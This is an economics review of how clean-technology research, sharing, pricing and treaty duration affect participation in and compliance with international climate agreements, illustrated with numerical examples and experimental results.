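Adoption lowers the cost of some technologies more than others. For solar panels, Barrett cites an estimate that public and private research accounts for 59 per cent of the fall in cost, economies of scale for 22 per cent and learning by doing for 7 per cent. This supports his case for research. It also suggests that making more panels directly lowered costs less than one might expect from increasing returns, although a growing market also gives firms a reason to do research.

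### Going first

Switching remains risky even when universal adoption would be stable. With a starting cost of 4, a country should adopt only if it expects at least 15 of the other 19 to do so, or about a 79 per cent chance that each will adopt. If it thinks each is as likely to adopt as not, it does better by staying out. Economists call the choice that does better at even odds "risk dominant". Adoption would become risk dominant only if research brought the starting cost under 2.9, well below the level at which universal adoption becomes stable.

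*Tipping Climate Negotiations* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2012) describes a "tipping set", a group of countries whose switch would lead all the others to follow. In the example, any 16 countries form such a set, and they need assurances only from one another. Heal and Kunreuther argue that climate negotiations as a whole have a tipping set. In Barrett's model, that would be true only if increasing returns were strong enough, and for ordinary emissions cuts they would not be.

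Narita and Wagner show that coordination becomes harder when countries adopt at different times. In their first model, some countries can use the technology straight away and others only in a second period. Suppose three of the 20 countries in the example can go first. If they all adopt, each loses 0.6 in the first period. Each then gets 19.8 in the second period if the other 17 follow, but loses another 0.6 if nobody does. Their decision therefore depends on whether they expect the others to follow. Present governments can't easily reassure each other that this will happen, because elections and economic conditions may change what their successors do.

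In a longer version of the model, countries can adopt or abandon the technology at any time, but switching is costly. Sometimes the number of early adopters determines whether all countries eventually adopt the technology or all abandon it. In other cases, both outcomes are possible from the same starting point, and which one occurs depends on countries' expectations. Expectations matter most when countries care about the future, switching costs are low, and the running cost depends heavily on how many others use the technology.

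Narita and Wagner draw two lessons for treaty design. Negotiators might prefer a technology that is expensive to abandon, because early adopters would be locked in and later ones could rely on them. A long-term goal such as the 2-degree limit on warming requires no immediate cuts, but it might also help if it leads countries to expect that others will eventually adopt. This depends on governments believing the goal, and several countries have missed their own emissions targets.

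### The wrong threshold or the wrong technology

States may also misjudge where the tipping point lies, or whether there is one. Suppose they believe the starting cost is 4 when it is really 5, and 16 countries switch because they expect the rest to follow. The other four won't. Each member gets 14, each outsider gets 16, and a member that left would get 15 if the others stayed. The treaty therefore doesn't enforce itself as expected, and has the same free-riding problem as an ordinary treaty.

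If adoption does tip, countries may be stuck with the technology. Suppose all 20 have adopted a technology whose cost started at 4, and a rival appears with a starting cost of 3 and the same increasing returns. Moving to the rival together would save each country 1, but the first to move would pay 3 instead of 0.2, so nobody moves alone. The same incentive that keeps countries in the treaty causes this lock-in. Barrett's 2006 paper cites Paul David's study of lock-in on the QWERTY keyboard and Robin Cowan's on nuclear reactors.

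A treaty can reduce this danger by restricting the old technology without naming a replacement. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, point out that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did so. But countries that choose different replacements may lose some of the increasing returns.

A stable outcome may also be worse than full cooperation on a different treaty. Suppose a technology solves only half as much of the problem, so that each adoption gives every country 0.5, and adopting costs 0.4 once everyone has it. Each country gets 9.6 and would get 9.5 by leaving, so universal adoption is stable. In the limits treaty from the first section, full cooperation would have given each country 16.5, but the stable coalition of four produced an average of only 3.3. The technology is therefore the better choice if countries expect the limits treaty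 to shrink to four members, but not if they think they can make full cooperation last.

### Groups that could choose their game

Barrett and Dannenberg tested that choice on 300 students at the University of Magdeburg, in 60 groups of five. In each round, every player received 5 tokens and decided whether to contribute all of them to a common good. Each contribution gave 2 tokens to every player in the prisoners' dilemma but only to contributors in the tipping games. In one tipping game, players could each earn as much as they would from full cooperation in the prisoners' dilemma. The other charged contributors an extra 2 tokens.

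| A player's tokens when this many others contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoners' dilemma, contributes | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Prisoners' dilemma, does not | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Cheaper tipping game, contributes | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Costlier tipping game, contributes | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Either tipping game, does not | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In two of the three treatments, each with 20 groups, players voted on which game to play, played it for five rounds and then voted again, four times in all. Everyone could see how the others had voted.

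When the cheaper tipping game was available, 11 groups chose it at the first vote and the other nine at the second. None switched back to the prisoners' dilemma, and nearly everyone contributed. When the tipping game was costlier, all 20 groups began with the prisoners' dilemma. Ten never left it, and only nine were playing the tipping game at the end. In the final phase, those nine earned an average of 7.5 tokens per round, compared with 5.5 for the groups playing the prisoners' dilemma.

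In this treatment, 62 per cent of players contributed in the first round of the prisoners' dilemma, but only 5 per cent of those still playing it did so in the twentieth. Groups that cooperated more were less likely to switch, so their partial success kept them in the game that paid less in the end. Among players whose groups never tried the tipping game, 82 per cent would still have recommended the prisoners' dilemma to newcomers. One player who had tried both suggested the prisoners' dilemma for people who trust each other and the tipping game for strangers.

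Barrett and Dannenberg compare this reluctance with the history of oil pollution at sea, where negotiators spent more than 50 years trying to limit discharges before they turned to equipment standards for tankers. The need to rely on others may partly explain the reluctance. They describe an earlier experiment by Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster in which the alternative to the prisoners' dilemma made cooperation the best choice whatever the other player did. After repeated votes, only two of 20 groups still chose the prisoners' dilemma.

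Because the groups chose their own game, those that switched might have been better at working together. The third treatment helps with this problem because its 20 groups had to play both the prisoners' dilemma and the costlier tipping game before they could vote. In these compulsory phases, groups earned slightly less in the tipping game, averaging about 6.5 tokens per round compared with about 7 in the prisoners' dilemma. Five groups failed to coordinate in the tipping game, and none of them later chose it. The other 15 all chose it at least once, and the 13 groups that played it in the last phase earned about 7.9 tokens per round.

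Barrett and Dannenberg think the five groups probably failed because they couldn't signal their intentions through a vote. In the other two treatments, every group that voted for a tipping game then coordinated. This is somewhat encouraging for treaties because negotiators also see who supports a proposal before anyone has to act on it. But the students knew exactly where the tipping point was and risked only a few euros, whereas governments would have to guess the threshold and would have far more to lose.

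The tipping games also gave players a stronger reason to contribute than increasing returns alone would give a country. A player who held back received nothing from the others' contributions, whereas a country that refuses a clean technology still benefits from the cooler climate. The games are closer to a treaty that also denies outsiders something they want, such as trade. Barrett and Dannenberg studied that kind of treaty in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019) and found that linking trade to a public good creates at best another coordination game, in which players do not reliably reach the better outcome. In the laboratory, the link helped some groups and hurt others, depending on how much they stood to gain from trade.

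## Who receives the technology: members only, or everyone

A treaty can deny outsiders the technology as well as trade. If only members receive the results of joint research, countries have a reason to join, but those that stay out will keep using the dirtier technology. Sharing the results with everyone removes that reason to join, but outsiders may then switch to the cleaner technology without joining.

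The models by Barrett and by Hoel and de Zeeuw treat research as a public good, open to every country. Research that members keep to themselves is a club good, meaning many can use it at once but outsiders can be excluded. A spillover is the part of the research that benefits countries that did not pay for it.

### Shared research as a reason to join

*R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1995) proposes linking an environmental agreement to an agreement on research cooperation. In the model, the environmental agreement would benefit all its members but is unstable by itself because each is tempted to free-ride. The research agreement is stable by itself. If countries can get the research only by also joining the environmental agreement, the combined agreement can be stable.

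In the version Carraro and Siniscalco published in 1997, as Rubio describes it, members share their research and avoid duplicating it, while outsiders receive none. Carraro and Siniscalco gave a numerical example in which every country joins, but they did not calculate how much the countries would gain.

In the 20-country limits treaty from the first section, where acting costs 3.5, each country gets 16.5 when all 20 are members but could get 19 by leaving. If members also share research only with each other, a country that leaves loses access to it. The country will stay if the research is worth at least 2.5 to it, the difference between the two payoffs. If some of the research reaches outsiders, a country loses less by leaving, so the research has to be worth more to keep it in.

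| Share of the research benefit that outsiders also get | Value to each member needed to keep all 20 in |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.5 |
| Half | 5 |
| 90 per cent | 25 |
| All | No amount is enough |

Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, accordingly recommend the link for cases where few of the benefits spill over to outsiders.

The shared research doesn't have to concern the climate, because any benefit that members can withhold from non-members would work the same way. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage* lists proposals to tie environmental treaties to trade and debt relief as well as to research. In such a treaty the technology is a reward for accepting limits. Unlike a pivotal technology, it may not change the cost of meeting them.

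### When members want a smaller club

Members may not want everyone to join. Carraro and Siniscalco point out that shared research gives members' firms a cost advantage over foreign rivals, and that this advantage shrinks as more countries gain access. Each additional research partner also contributes less than the one before.

Suppose a treaty can have up to ten members, the research is worth 12 to each member, and each additional member reduces this value by 1.5.

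| Members | Value of research to each | Payoff per member | Payoff per outsider | Total for 20 countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 12 | 18.5 | 10 | 285 |
| 16 | 3 | 15.5 | 16 | 312 |
| 17 | 1.5 | 15 | 17 | 306 |

If anyone could join, the treaty would grow to 16 members and stop there, because a seventeenth would get 15 inside but already gets 16 outside. But the first ten members would rather stop at ten, because each then gets 18.5 instead of 15.5. Six countries would like to join but can't, and the other four prefer to free-ride. Carraro and Siniscalco describe the same three groups. In this example, exclusion lowers the 20 countries' total payoff by 27 and leaves six fewer of them acting on the problem.

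A treaty that controls a valuable technology can be small because its members refuse applicants, even when a larger treaty could survive the incentive to free-ride. The usual test of external stability would miss this problem because it assumes open membership.

### Partial spillovers in Rubio's model

Rubio thinks some of the technology will inevitably reach outsiders. In his model, members pool all their research, while outsiders benefit from only a fraction $\gamma$ of other countries' research. He also drops the link to an emissions treaty, so countries agree only on research and then choose their own energy use.

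Let $x$ be the research that a country does itself. Its effective research $y$ also includes what it receives from others:

$$y_{\text{member}} = X_m + \gamma X_o, \qquad y_{\text{outsider}} = x + \gamma X_{\text{others}}.$$

$X_m$ is the total research of all members, $X_o$ is the total for all outsiders, and $X_{\text{others}}$ is the total for all countries except the outsider in question. The spillover is therefore 1 between members and $\gamma$ otherwise. As effective research rises, a country's energy becomes cleaner, and at $y = 1$ it produces no emissions.

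Rubio's numerical example has ten countries and a $\gamma$ of 0.05. An amount $x$ of research costs a country $10x^2$. A country working entirely alone would need to do 1 unit of research to get clean energy, at a cost of 10. If ten countries pool their research, each needs to do only 0.1 units, at a cost of 0.1, so the total cost is 1. This saving is most of the reason to join.

The results depend on how much harm a unit of emissions does to each country.

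| Harm per unit of emissions | Payoff without a treaty | Payoff per member if all ten join | Payoff for leaving the treaty of ten | Members of the stable treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.002 | 49.80 | 49.90 | 49.93 | 6 |
| 0.107 | 40.51 | 49.90 | 49.01 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 31.42 | 49.90 | 47.77 | 10 |

When the harm is 0.002, a country that leaves the treaty of ten saves nearly all of the 0.1 it was spending on research. The other nine then stop short of completely clean energy, but the resulting emissions harm the country that left by only 0.07. Countries therefore gain by leaving, and the treaty shrinks to six members.

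At 0.107, the nine remaining members still develop clean energy, but only a twentieth of their research reaches the country that left. Completing the technology on its own would cost that country about 9, so it continues to pollute. Its own emissions then cause it 0.93 of harm, while it saves only 0.04 on research.

Full cooperation raises each country's payoff by 23.2 per cent when the harm is 0.107, but by only about 0.2 per cent when it is 0.002. Unlike in the participation game, the complete treaty is stable where it raises payoffs most. It could also grow one country at a time, because at a harm of 0.107 an outsider gains by joining however many members there already are. With three members, for example, joining raises an outsider's payoff from 43.62 to 43.96. Countries therefore don't need the assurances about each other's plans that the switching treaty required.

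This works only if the technology eliminates emissions. Rubio notes that in a similar model he built with El-Sayed, at most six countries cooperate if some emissions remain, however many countries there are. He also assumes that clean energy costs nothing extra to use once the research is done. If adopting it cost a country more than the country itself gained, members could free-ride on adoption, as they could in Hoel and de Zeeuw's model.

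### How much can reach outsiders

Rubio writes in his abstract that the complete treaty is stable if spillovers are "not very important", but he argues in the text that larger spillovers help as long as $\gamma$ stays below 1.

The apparent conflict comes mainly from his proof. His formal result covers values of $\gamma$ up to a limit, about 0.68 for ten countries. He extends the argument to values of 0.71 and above, and expects it to hold between 0.68 and 0.71. Below 0.68, more spillover makes stability easier to establish. His formula guarantees a stable treaty of ten once harm reaches 0.139 when $\gamma$ is 0.05, but that threshold falls to 0.036 when $\gamma$ is 0.5.

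Spillovers can help keep the treaty stable because they also run from the outsider to the members. A country that leaves has a reason to do more research because it knows that its work will also reduce the other nine countries' emissions. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the harm is 0.107, the leaver does about half of the research and the nine members together do the rest. The leaver's half costs it 2.5, compared with 0.1 inside the treaty.

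This depends on all countries deciding at the same time how much research to do. If the country that leaves could convince the other nine beforehand that it would do no research, they would do all of it. The table applies Rubio's model to both situations, with the harm at 0.107. A country that stays in the treaty gets 49.90 in every case.

| Spillover to outsiders ($\gamma$) | Leaver's payoff if all choose at once | Leaver's payoff if it first refuses to do research |
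| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 49.01 | 48.99 |
| 0.5 | 48.84 | 49.47 |
| 0.99 | 47.47 | 49.99 |

Once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.91, a country that can commit to doing nothing does better by leaving the treaty. Moderate spillovers are therefore compatible with a complete treaty, but Rubio's case for very large ones is fragile, because governments can often make that commitment believable by leaving research out of their budgets.

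### Would members really withhold it?

Another weakness of the threat to withhold clean technology is that the members want outsiders to use it. At a harm of 0.107 in Rubio's example, each of the nine remaining members loses 0.93 from the leaver's emissions. They could avoid this loss by giving the leaver the technology, which they have already developed. A country that expected this could leave, spend nothing on research and get 50 instead of 49.90.

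Carraro and Siniscalco make a similar point about threats to increase emissions, which countries are unlikely to carry out because they would harm themselves. A threat to withhold a technology is more credible when members benefit from withholding it. They would benefit if the technology were research that gives their firms an advantage over foreign competitors, or an AI system that they would not want a rival to have in any case. But members who benefit from withholding a technology may also prefer a small club.

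### An experiment on sharing with outsiders

If members do share a clean technology, outsiders may use it. Bosetti, Heugues and Tavoni, in *Luring others into climate action*, tested this with 434 students at Bocconi University in Milan, who played in groups of seven. Each player had 50 tokens to divide between a dirty investment and a clean one. A token in the dirty investment paid 10 but cost every player in the group 1, while a token in the clean investment paid 6 and harmed nobody. If a group put more than 105 of its 350 tokens into the dirty investment, its members faced a 50 per cent chance of losing all their earnings.

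In most versions of the game, players first decided whether to join a coalition. A fixed rule then limited each member's dirty investment to 5 tokens in a coalition of two, rising to 15 in a coalition of all seven. Outsiders saw the coalition's size before choosing freely.

In the versions with innovation, each member who joined raised the return on the clean investment by either 2 or 7 per cent of its original value. Depending on the version, the higher return went to members only or to everyone. Even when all seven joined and the increase was the larger one, the clean investment returned 8.94 per token, slightly less than the 9 that the dirty one returned after deducting the investor's own share of the harm.

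The standard theory predicted that all seven players would join if the innovation benefit was large and reserved for members, and that only two would join if everyone shared it. In the laboratory, an average of 4.3 students joined when the benefit was reserved for members and 2.5 joined when everyone shared it. This is the paper's much-quoted drop of about 40 per cent in coalition size, compared with the drop of about 70 per cent that the theory predicted.

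| Innovation benefit | Who receives it | Average members | Tokens per outsider in the clean investment | Group tokens in the dirty investment | Groups over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | Members | 2.5 | 19.9 | 154 | 81% |
| Small | Everyone | 1.8 | 26.0 | 137 | 68% |
| Large | Members | 4.3 | 23.4 | 117 | 56% |
| Large | Everyone | 2.5 | 23.6 | 139 | 59% |

When the benefit was small, sharing it with outsiders worked well. The coalition lost less than one member on average, and each outsider put about 6 more tokens into the clean investment. Groups also stayed within the limit more often.

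When the benefit was large, outsiders invested almost the same amount in the clean project whether or not they shared the benefit. This comparison slightly understates their response, because the smaller coalition left them less room for dirty investment. After allowing for coalition size, Bosetti and colleagues found that outsiders invested less in the dirty project when they shared the benefit, but not by enough to make up for the loss of nearly two members. According to the paper, spillovers reduced total dirty investment despite the smaller coalitions, but its averages support this only for the small benefit. With the large benefit, dirty investment rose from 117 to 139 tokens.

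Bosetti and colleagues recommend sharing a technology with non-members if its benefits are modest, and committing in advance to some exclusivity if it is valuable enough to attract a large coalition. Their results fit this advice, because a treaty that few countries would join anyway can lose few members by sharing.

Most groups still exceeded the limit under both approaches. The rule for members may have contributed to this, because it required the largest sacrifice from the smallest coalitions. A real treaty could require less of its first members, although outsiders would then have to do more.

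### Simulations with real regions

Economists who have simulated treaties between real regions disagree about whether sharing technology attracts members. According to Rubio's summary, Buchner and Carraro (2004), Kemfert (2004) and Lessmann and Edenhofer (2011) support the view that technology cooperation can increase membership, whether it supplements an emissions treaty or replaces it. Two studies by Nagashima and co-authors, including the one with Dellink described earlier, reach more pessimistic conclusions.

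Who benefits from the technology could explain part of this disagreement. In *Research cooperation and international standards in a model of coalition stability*, Lessmann and Edenhofer (2011) found that research cooperation is less effective at raising participation when it concerns technology for cutting emissions. The club-good argument would predict this, because members cannot keep part of the benefit, a cooler climate, to themselves.

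Keeping the technology within the treaty may not be enough to make a large coalition stable either. In *Environmental Agreements, Research and Technological Spillovers*, Eichner and Kollenbach model countries that choose their emissions, their research and how much renewable energy capacity to build. Research cooperation and technology transfers between members can each enlarge the stable coalition. But when they fit the model to real data, the coalition under their "complete contract" is still quite small.

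Larger membership also doesn't guarantee lower emissions. Buchner and Carraro, in *Economic and Environmental Effectiveness of a Technology-Based Protocol*, warn that cooperation on technology, though easier for countries to sustain, may not reduce emissions enough without any commitment to control them.

A technology treaty might raise emissions at first. *Technology Treaties and Climate Change* (Gersbach and Riekhof, 2019) cites a 2007 paper by Strand showing that this can happen if there is no market in emissions permits. One possible reason is that owners of coal and oil who expect a clean competitor will sell more while they still can.

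### Charging for access

Members could also sell the technology to outsiders, which would spread it without making it free. In Rubio's ten-country example with a harm of 0.107, suppose that some countries develop clean energy together and sell it to each of the others for 0.5. An outsider will buy, because going without would cost it about 0.9. Ignoring the little research that outsiders would do themselves, the payoffs are:

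| Producers | Buyers | Payoff per producer | Payoff per buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 50.10 | 49.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 49.93 | 49.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 49.90 | no buyers |

Every country would rather produce the technology than buy it, so all ten join and none has to buy it. Any price between about 0.1 and 0.9 has this effect. Below 0.1, a member of the ten-country treaty would do better to leave and buy the technology. Above 0.9, an outsider would rather do without it and keep polluting.

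A price also makes the penalty for leaving more believable, because members gain from selling the technology but would hurt themselves by withholding it. However, the treaty must fix the price in advance. If the nine remaining members negotiated with a country that had already left, they would gain 8.3 in total from its switch to clean energy, while the country would gain only 0.93. To split these gains equally, the nine would have to pay the country 3.7 to take the technology.

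These examples treat the technology as the property of governments, but private firms often hold the patents. Gersbach and Riekhof propose a "Tech Treaty" for that situation. It adds three rules to an international market in emissions permits, in which each country decides how many permits to issue:

1. Each country hands over a fixed share of its permits to an international agency, which sells them.
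2. The agency uses the money to increase the licence income of a firm that invents a better way to cut emissions.
3. The firm receives this extra money only if it offers the technology to all buyers at a single price.

The price then falls to what firms in the country with the least to gain are willing to pay, so that every participating country adopts the technology. The agency's payments give firms a reason to do the research even at this low price. Suppose research costs 15 and has a one in ten chance of producing an invention that would earn 100 in licence fees. The expected income is only 10, so a firm would not try. If the agency doubled the licence income, the expected income would rise to 20, making the research worthwhile. Unlike a research subsidy, this arrangement doesn't require officials to choose a technology before anyone knows whether it will sell.

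In Gersbach and Riekhof's model, raising the share of permits that the agency sells leads more firms to do research and makes an invention more likely, if the number of permits stays the same. Countries respond to the higher share by issuing fewer permits when research is expensive, provided that the permit price does not react too strongly. Otherwise, they might issue more, which would undo some of the benefit.

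These results largely take the group of participating countries as given, so they don't show that the treaty would attract members. One suggestion is that participants could form a club by charging outsiders high licence fees. Those fees would have to stay low enough for outsiders to buy, or the club would lose the emissions cuts it wants from them.

Patents can also weaken countries' commitments. According to Gersbach and Riekhof, *The Climate Policy Hold-Up* by Goeschl and Perino finds that intellectual property rights may create a hold-up problem. A country that has promised deep emissions cuts needs the technology badly, so the patent holder can charge it more. Countries that foresee this have a reason to promise less. Rubio summarises the same work as finding that the spread of green technology can even reduce countries' total emissions cuts.

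The Tech Treaty's single price prevents a patent holder from charging the most committed countries more than the rest, but it doesn't remove the problem completely. If countries issue fewer permits, permits become more expensive, and every firm will then pay more for a technology that reduces its need for them.

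## How long and how deeply states commit when technology takes years to develop

Other governments, like patent holders, can exploit a country's earlier choices. If a country invests in clean technology before a treaty is negotiated, they can ask it for larger emissions cuts because it can now make them more cheaply. Expecting this, the country invests less, which is another form of the hold-up problem.

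Suppose two countries build clean power in the first period and negotiate in the second, when they will divide 100 units of emissions so that both use the same amount of energy. Each unit of emissions provides one unit of energy, which is worth 3. One country could build 20 units of clean power at a cost of 2 each.

If it builds them, the two countries will have 120 units of energy, or 60 each. The treaty will therefore allow the builder only 40 units of emissions and give the other country 60. The builder would pay 40 for 10 extra units of energy worth 30, so it does better not to build, even though the two countries together would gain 20. If 20 countries split the energy equally, the builder would keep only one of the 20 units it added. If the two countries had instead fixed their emissions shares at 50 each beforehand, the builder would keep all 20.

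As evidence, Harstad cites a 2008 *New York Times* report that leaders seeking concessions thought countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy. This suggests that governments make the argument, but not that anyone invested less because of it.

A treaty could avoid the problem by specifying investment as well as emissions, making it what economists call a complete contract. Kyoto was an incomplete contract because it capped emissions and left investment to each country. Harstad cites Golombek and Hoel's explanation that no country or agency could verify every aspect of another country's research policy.

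### When a short treaty is worse than none

The table applies Harstad's one-period model to three countries. Each wants 10 units of energy, and a shortfall of $s$ units costs it $s^2/2$. Total emissions of $G$ cost each country $G^2/2$, and each unit of clean capacity costs 1.

| | Clean capacity per country | Energy used per country | Total emissions | Total cost per country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
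| No treaty | 7.33 | 8 | 2 | 11.33 |
| Caps negotiated after investment | 6.67 | 7 | 1 | 11.67 |
| Caps negotiated before investment | 8.89 | 9 | 0.33 | 9.44 |

A treaty negotiated after countries invest halves emissions but leaves every country worse off than no treaty would. Countries build less capacity because they expect the treaty to reduce emissions anyway. Harstad makes this result conditional on the cost of capacity, but it follows from his equations for three or more countries at any cost at which they still build some capacity. Two countries would be equally well off with or without the treaty.

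The countries can't easily avoid this by agreeing not to negotiate, because once each had built 7.33 units expecting no treaty, negotiating caps would save each another 0.8.

Negotiating the caps first gives the best possible result, because each country then keeps all the energy from its own investment.

### How long should the caps last?

That result assumes that clean capacity is worthless when the caps expire. Suppose instead that a unit costing 1 is still worth 0.5 at the next negotiation. If the three countries had already agreed on the next caps, each would count all of that value, so the unit would effectively cost 0.5. If they still have to negotiate, each expects to keep only a third of the value, so the unit effectively costs 0.83 and countries build fewer units.

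Countries invest too little only just before the caps expire, so a longer treaty postpones the problem. Tighter caps also help, because a country allowed to emit less needs more clean capacity. In the example, each country's cap would have to be 0.33 units tighter to restore the lost investment. Harstad concludes that shorter treaties need deeper cuts.

But longer treaties are more likely to lock in the wrong caps. In Harstad's model, the best treaty length is therefore shorter when uncertainty is greater, and longer when technology is durable or spills over to other countries. Kyoto's first commitment period lasted five years and its second eight, while countries update their Paris pledges every five years. Hold-up may be weaker under Paris because each country sets its own pledge, although others can still press it to do more.

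*Designing Climate Treaties*, a 2015 Belfer Center brief by Harstad, proposes that commitments stay in force until all signatories agree to change them. It notes that trade agreements seldom expire but are often renegotiated.

This can also reverse the bargaining advantage. Suppose the two countries in the first example start with caps of 30 each. A country that has built 20 units of clean power can use 50 units of energy without a new deal, while the other can use only 30 and badly needs a new deal. Countries therefore have a reason to invest before they renegotiate and loosen the caps. Harstad shows that this can produce the best outcome, even though it might look to an observer like governments breaking their promises.

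It works only if countries believe that the original caps will bind when talks fail. A government that has not invested might withdraw, as Canada did from Kyoto.

### Leaving investment out to attract members

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed set of members. In the model in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016), countries decide whether to join, and members choose how long the treaty lasts. If the treaty covers both emissions and investment, at most three countries join, however much they care about the future. If it covers only emissions, the coalition can be much larger.

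Suppose ten countries are expected to join and one stays out:

1. The other nine expect it to join next time, so they sign a treaty for only one period.
2. With another negotiation coming, they build only as much clean capacity as they would without a treaty.
3. Emissions are then higher, which also harms the country that stayed out.

The details in Harstad's lecture notes allow a numerical example. Suppose that building more clean capacity and using less energy become more costly at the same rate, and that countries value a payoff next period at 95 per cent of the same payoff now. In the units of the quadratic model from the first section, the tenth country gains 31.5 by using more energy while it stays out, but loses 38.5 from the missing clean capacity, after subtracting its savings on its own investment. It therefore joins. If the treaty had also covered investment, the nine would have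 kept building almost as much, and the tenth would have gained 61.4 by staying out.

The nine also have to prefer waiting to signing a long treaty without the tenth. By waiting, each loses 30.4 in investment for one period but gains 16.6 in every later period from having a tenth member. In a very large coalition, one more member adds relatively little, so the others would sign without it.

These two conditions limit the size of the coalition. In the table, the relative cost measures how steeply the cost of clean capacity rises compared with the cost of using less energy.

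| Relative cost of clean technology | Largest stable coalition |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 60 |
| 1 | 41 |
| 1.25 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 |

If clean technology is cheap, the remaining members would lose too much by waiting. If it is expensive, they would not have built much anyway, so the country that stays out loses little.

A large coalition is possible in this model but not guaranteed, because a coalition of any size from two members up to the limit is stable. Harstad suggests that likely participants could announce a target number of members to help countries expect the larger treaty.

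This is a serious objection to adding technology commitments to a limits agreement, since they could remove the reason to join. It doesn't show that limits agreements do better than technology agreements, because Harstad's notes leave out treaties that cover investment but not emissions. The model also treats technology as clean capacity that each country builds for itself, so it doesn't cover breakthroughs from joint research.

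### How believable is the threat?

The nine wait only because they expect the tenth country to return. If they would otherwise sign a long treaty after one period, they must believe the chance of its return is at least about 10 per cent. In a coalition of 41, the other 40 would have to believe the chance is about one half. A government that could convince the others it would never join could therefore escape the punishment.

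The members must also choose the treaty's length after they know who has joined. If someone else fixes the length beforehand, the treaty is again limited to three members. Kyoto is a poor test of the theory because negotiators set its first commitment period before countries ratified it.

The nine would also want to write investment into their one-period treaty, because this would protect them from hold-up. If they could, the threat would disappear. In Harstad's notes, countries that can choose to make investment enforceable never do so in equilibrium. But the option may still change the outcome, depending on when they can use it.

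Another assumption is that new technology is not ready until the next period. Eichner and Kollenbach's reply, *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, adds a second technology that countries can build and use within the same period. Countries don't underinvest in this technology before a treaty expires, because they can use it while the current caps still apply.

They cite estimates that solar or onshore wind capacity takes less than two years to build, a large hydroelectric plant 5 to 10 years, and an offshore wind farm 4 to 13. If the faster technology is cheap enough, countries rely mainly on it and the largest stable coalition falls back to three countries. In their example with 60 countries, making the faster technology cheaper shrinks by nearly two thirds the range of slow-technology costs at which all 60 would join.

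Eichner and Kollenbach also treat a period as five or ten years, which weakens the result further. If governments discount the future by 5 per cent a year, Battaglini and Harstad's formulas allow up to 81 members with one-year periods, but only 17 with five-year periods and 9 with ten-year periods. Coalitions reach even these sizes only if the cost of clean technology is at its most favourable level.

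Harstad reports that Kováč and Schmidt (2021) obtained large coalitions even without hold-up, in a model where the remaining members cannot sign a one-period agreement. How long a failed negotiation delays cooperation may therefore matter more than hold-up.

### Research before countries decide to join

In Battaglini and Harstad's model, countries decide whether to join while most of the investment is still to come. Other economists have studied the case where each country does its research first and negotiates emissions afterwards. According to Rubio, Helm and Schmidt (2015) found that early research makes free-riding more attractive. One possible reason is that a country keeps its research results whether or not it later joins.

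Hong and Karp (2012) reached a more hopeful result by allowing mixed strategies, in which each country joins with a certain probability. According to Rubio, they found that participation and welfare are higher when investment is higher.

The 20-country example from the first section shows how mixed strategies can change the effect of research. When acting costs 3.5, countries are indifferent between joining and staying out if each of the others joins with a probability of about 4 per cent, and the expected total gain is only 0.6. If research lowers the cost to 1.5, the probability rises to nearly 7 per cent and the expected total gain to 18. With pure strategies, where each country either joins or stays out for certain, the same research would reduce the total gain from 66 to 37.

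Research therefore helps countries when they use mixed strategies and hurts them when they don't, but at either cost they do better without mixed strategies. Hong and Karp also found that countries that dislike risk are more likely to join, because mixed strategies make it uncertain how many others will.

Both results concern research that each country chooses alone. Rubio places Urpelainen (2014) with Battaglini and Harstad in a separate group of studies on climate negotiations where countries may also cooperate on developing the technology.

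### Technology that makes a promise easier to keep

Countries that have joined a treaty may still break it, but earlier investment can reduce the temptation. Suppose a country wants 10 units of energy and has promised to emit no more than 2. As before, a shortfall of $s$ units does it $s^2/2$ units of harm. Each further unit of emissions now does it 1 unit of harm, so if it cheats, it will emit until it is only 1 unit short.

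| Clean capacity | Shortfall if it complies | Immediate gain from cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 |

Suppose cheating would end cooperation, and future cooperation is worth 2 to a country today. The country will cheat if it has 4 units of clean capacity but comply if it has 6. Technology that makes a country more willing to comply in this way is called compliance technology. Harstad, Lancia and Russo, in *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements*, find that when countries are not patient enough to sustain the ideal treaty, the best available one makes them invest more in green technology than the ideal would. In the example, the last two units might cost more than their energy is worth, but they make the country's promise to comply credible.

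The same reasoning applies in reverse to adaptation and to technology that makes emitting more attractive, such as drilling equipment. A country with good sea walls would lose less if cooperation ended, so the treaty may have to limit its spending on them. In lecture notes from 2016, Harstad adds that small countries and those that benefit little from cooperation have the greatest strategic need to invest.

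Technology can also give countries earlier warning of cheating. If a country fails to invest, the others see this before anyone emits and can stop making their own cuts in the same period. In the simple repeated game described in the first section, members kept to the best cuts only if they valued the next period's payoff at least half as much as the current one. In Harstad's version with investment, the early warning lowers this threshold to as little as a quarter, depending on the cost of clean technology.

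But more clean technology can weaken compliance. If it is cheap and countries rely on it heavily, their main temptation is to skip investing in it. Other countries deter this by threatening to emit more, but the threat is less believable if they have so much clean power that they no longer need to. Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2021), in *Prices vs. Quantities for Self-Enforcing Agreements*, conclude that a treaty with emissions caps may then have to punish countries for investing too much. A climate treaty seems unlikely to penalise a country for building too many wind farms. A treaty with some other punishment, such as trade restrictions, might not need to punish overinvestment.

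Harstad and his co-authors conclude that a treaty should regulate technology as well as emissions even if no research spills over between countries. Battaglini and Harstad's result suggests the opposite, because regulating investment removes the threat that attracts members.

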